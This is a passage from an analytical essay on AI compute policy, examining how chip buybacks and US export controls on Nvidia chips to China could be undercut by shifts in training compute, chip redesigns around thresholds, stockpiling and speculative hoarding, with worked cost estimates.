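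Epoch AI illustrates this with rough costs. A model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training, cutting the total cost by 89 per cent. Meanwhile, by press estimates, OpenAI's yearly spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion, because experiments used more compute. A government that had paid OpenAI to shrink its final training runs would have recorded a large cut in a year when the company used more compute overall.

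Epoch AI thinks that competition left OpenAI too little time to apply the new techniques to a larger model. OpenAI wasn't avoiding a rule. The swap took little compute only because post-training had been a small share of the total. Once post-training makes up most of the total, tripling it takes nearly as much compute as tripling everything. Epoch AI expected developers to reach that point soon, and thought that post-training compute probably couldn't keep growing so fast for much more than a year. It forecast that GPT-6 would need more compute again, and Fithian's estimate of how many chips OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra seems to fit that forecast.

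A company can also use less compute for training and more for each answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts the compute needed per answer by a factor of about 10. If the trade-off works equally well in reverse, a developer that cut its training compute by 90 per cent could make up for it with about 3 to 10 times more compute per answer. A company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly supply that much, but a laboratory running one model on a few hard problems might. A buyback aimed at training chips would therefore hold back the company more than the laboratory.

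### Buying ahead of a limit

Owners can also respond to a cut before it happens. The nearest evidence comes from American export rules, which impose limits without payments. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that had both high processing power and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The links on Nvidia's A100 ran at exactly 600. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version whose links ran at 400.

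In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, most of them for delivery the following year, amid fears of tighter rules. The new rules, issued that October, dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 under control. Within a week the government told Nvidia that the rules applied immediately instead of after the planned 30 days. Cutting the notice period can limit stockpiling, but it doesn't affect chips that buyers have already received.

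Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the H100's peak arithmetic, which kept it under the new limits, but its memory was faster than the H100's. Generating text uses only a small part of a chip's arithmetic capacity, so the H20 lost little performance on that work. A buyback that priced chips by peak arithmetic would encourage similar designs, and owners would sell the chips with the most arithmetic and keep the ones with the best memory.

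The evidence that Nvidia designed chips around the rule is stronger than the evidence that Chinese companies stockpiled chips. Nvidia changed the one feature that the rule measured, which is hard to explain except as a response to the rule. The orders of 2023 came during a worldwide rush for AI chips after the success of ChatGPT, and Chinese companies would have bought many of them anyway. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of stockpiling from the effect of that rush.

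### How large a payment would have to be

Owners who expect a payment will probably buy more boats, or more chips, until each one's earnings fall to its price minus the present value of the payment. In the fishing model, the total that owners could earn was fixed, so a payment worth 1 per cent of the price added about 1 per cent to the fleet. Chip buyers might respond more strongly, because cheaper compute attracts new uses. If a chip's earnings fall by only 1 per cent when the number of chips rises by 3 per cent, a payment worth 1 per cent of the price adds 3 per cent to the number of chips. If factories can't make more chips, the expected payment mainly raises their price.

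Unlike the owner of a cod trawler, the owner of a chip can usually resell it or move it to other work, so only the part of a buyback payment above the market price gives anyone a reason to buy more. If the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year, an H100 bought for $31,000 is worth at most about $10,600 after three years. Suppose buyers think there is a one in ten chance that the government will then offer more. At a 10 per cent annual discount rate, the offer would have to be about $4,100 above the market price, or $14,700 in all, for that chance to be worth 1 per cent of the purchase price today.

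An expected payment would have to be very large to change total investment in AI much. Nvidia's data-centre sales alone run at about $356 billion a year. If everyone knew that a government would spend $10 billion on premiums over the market price in three years' time, that money would be worth $7.5 billion today. Owners as a group would spend about that much more on chips, which is 0.7 per cent of three years' sales. Raising purchases by a tenth over those years would take premiums of about $140 billion. In the invented fishery, by comparison, $66 million announced ten years ahead raised the number of boats by almost half.

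An expected limit on chip sales could increase early orders far more than an expected buyback. Suppose a chip costing $31,000 would earn $12,000 a year for three years, but buyers expect the government to stop new sales after the first year, which would raise the chip's earnings to $18,000 a year. The extra $6,000 in each of the last two years is worth about $10,400 today, a third of the purchase price. A one in ten chance of the limit therefore adds as much value as a one in ten chance of a payment, after three years, of more than double the chip's market price at that time. If a plan combined a buyback with a halt to sales, the halt would cause most of the early orders. If the government also allocated rights to use compute based on how many chips each company already had, companies would have another reason to buy early, just as fishers have a reason to catch more when they expect quotas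 to be based on past catches.

The prospect of a buyback would most clearly affect old chips. Suppose a worn-out chip would fetch $50 as scrap and costs $10 a year to store. A one in ten chance of selling it to the government for $2,000 in three years is worth about $150 today, so the owner keeps it in a warehouse. If many owners did the same, a buyback could spend much of its money on hardware that nobody had used for years. A test of past use, like those for boats, would exclude such chips, but it works best in a first round that owners did not expect.
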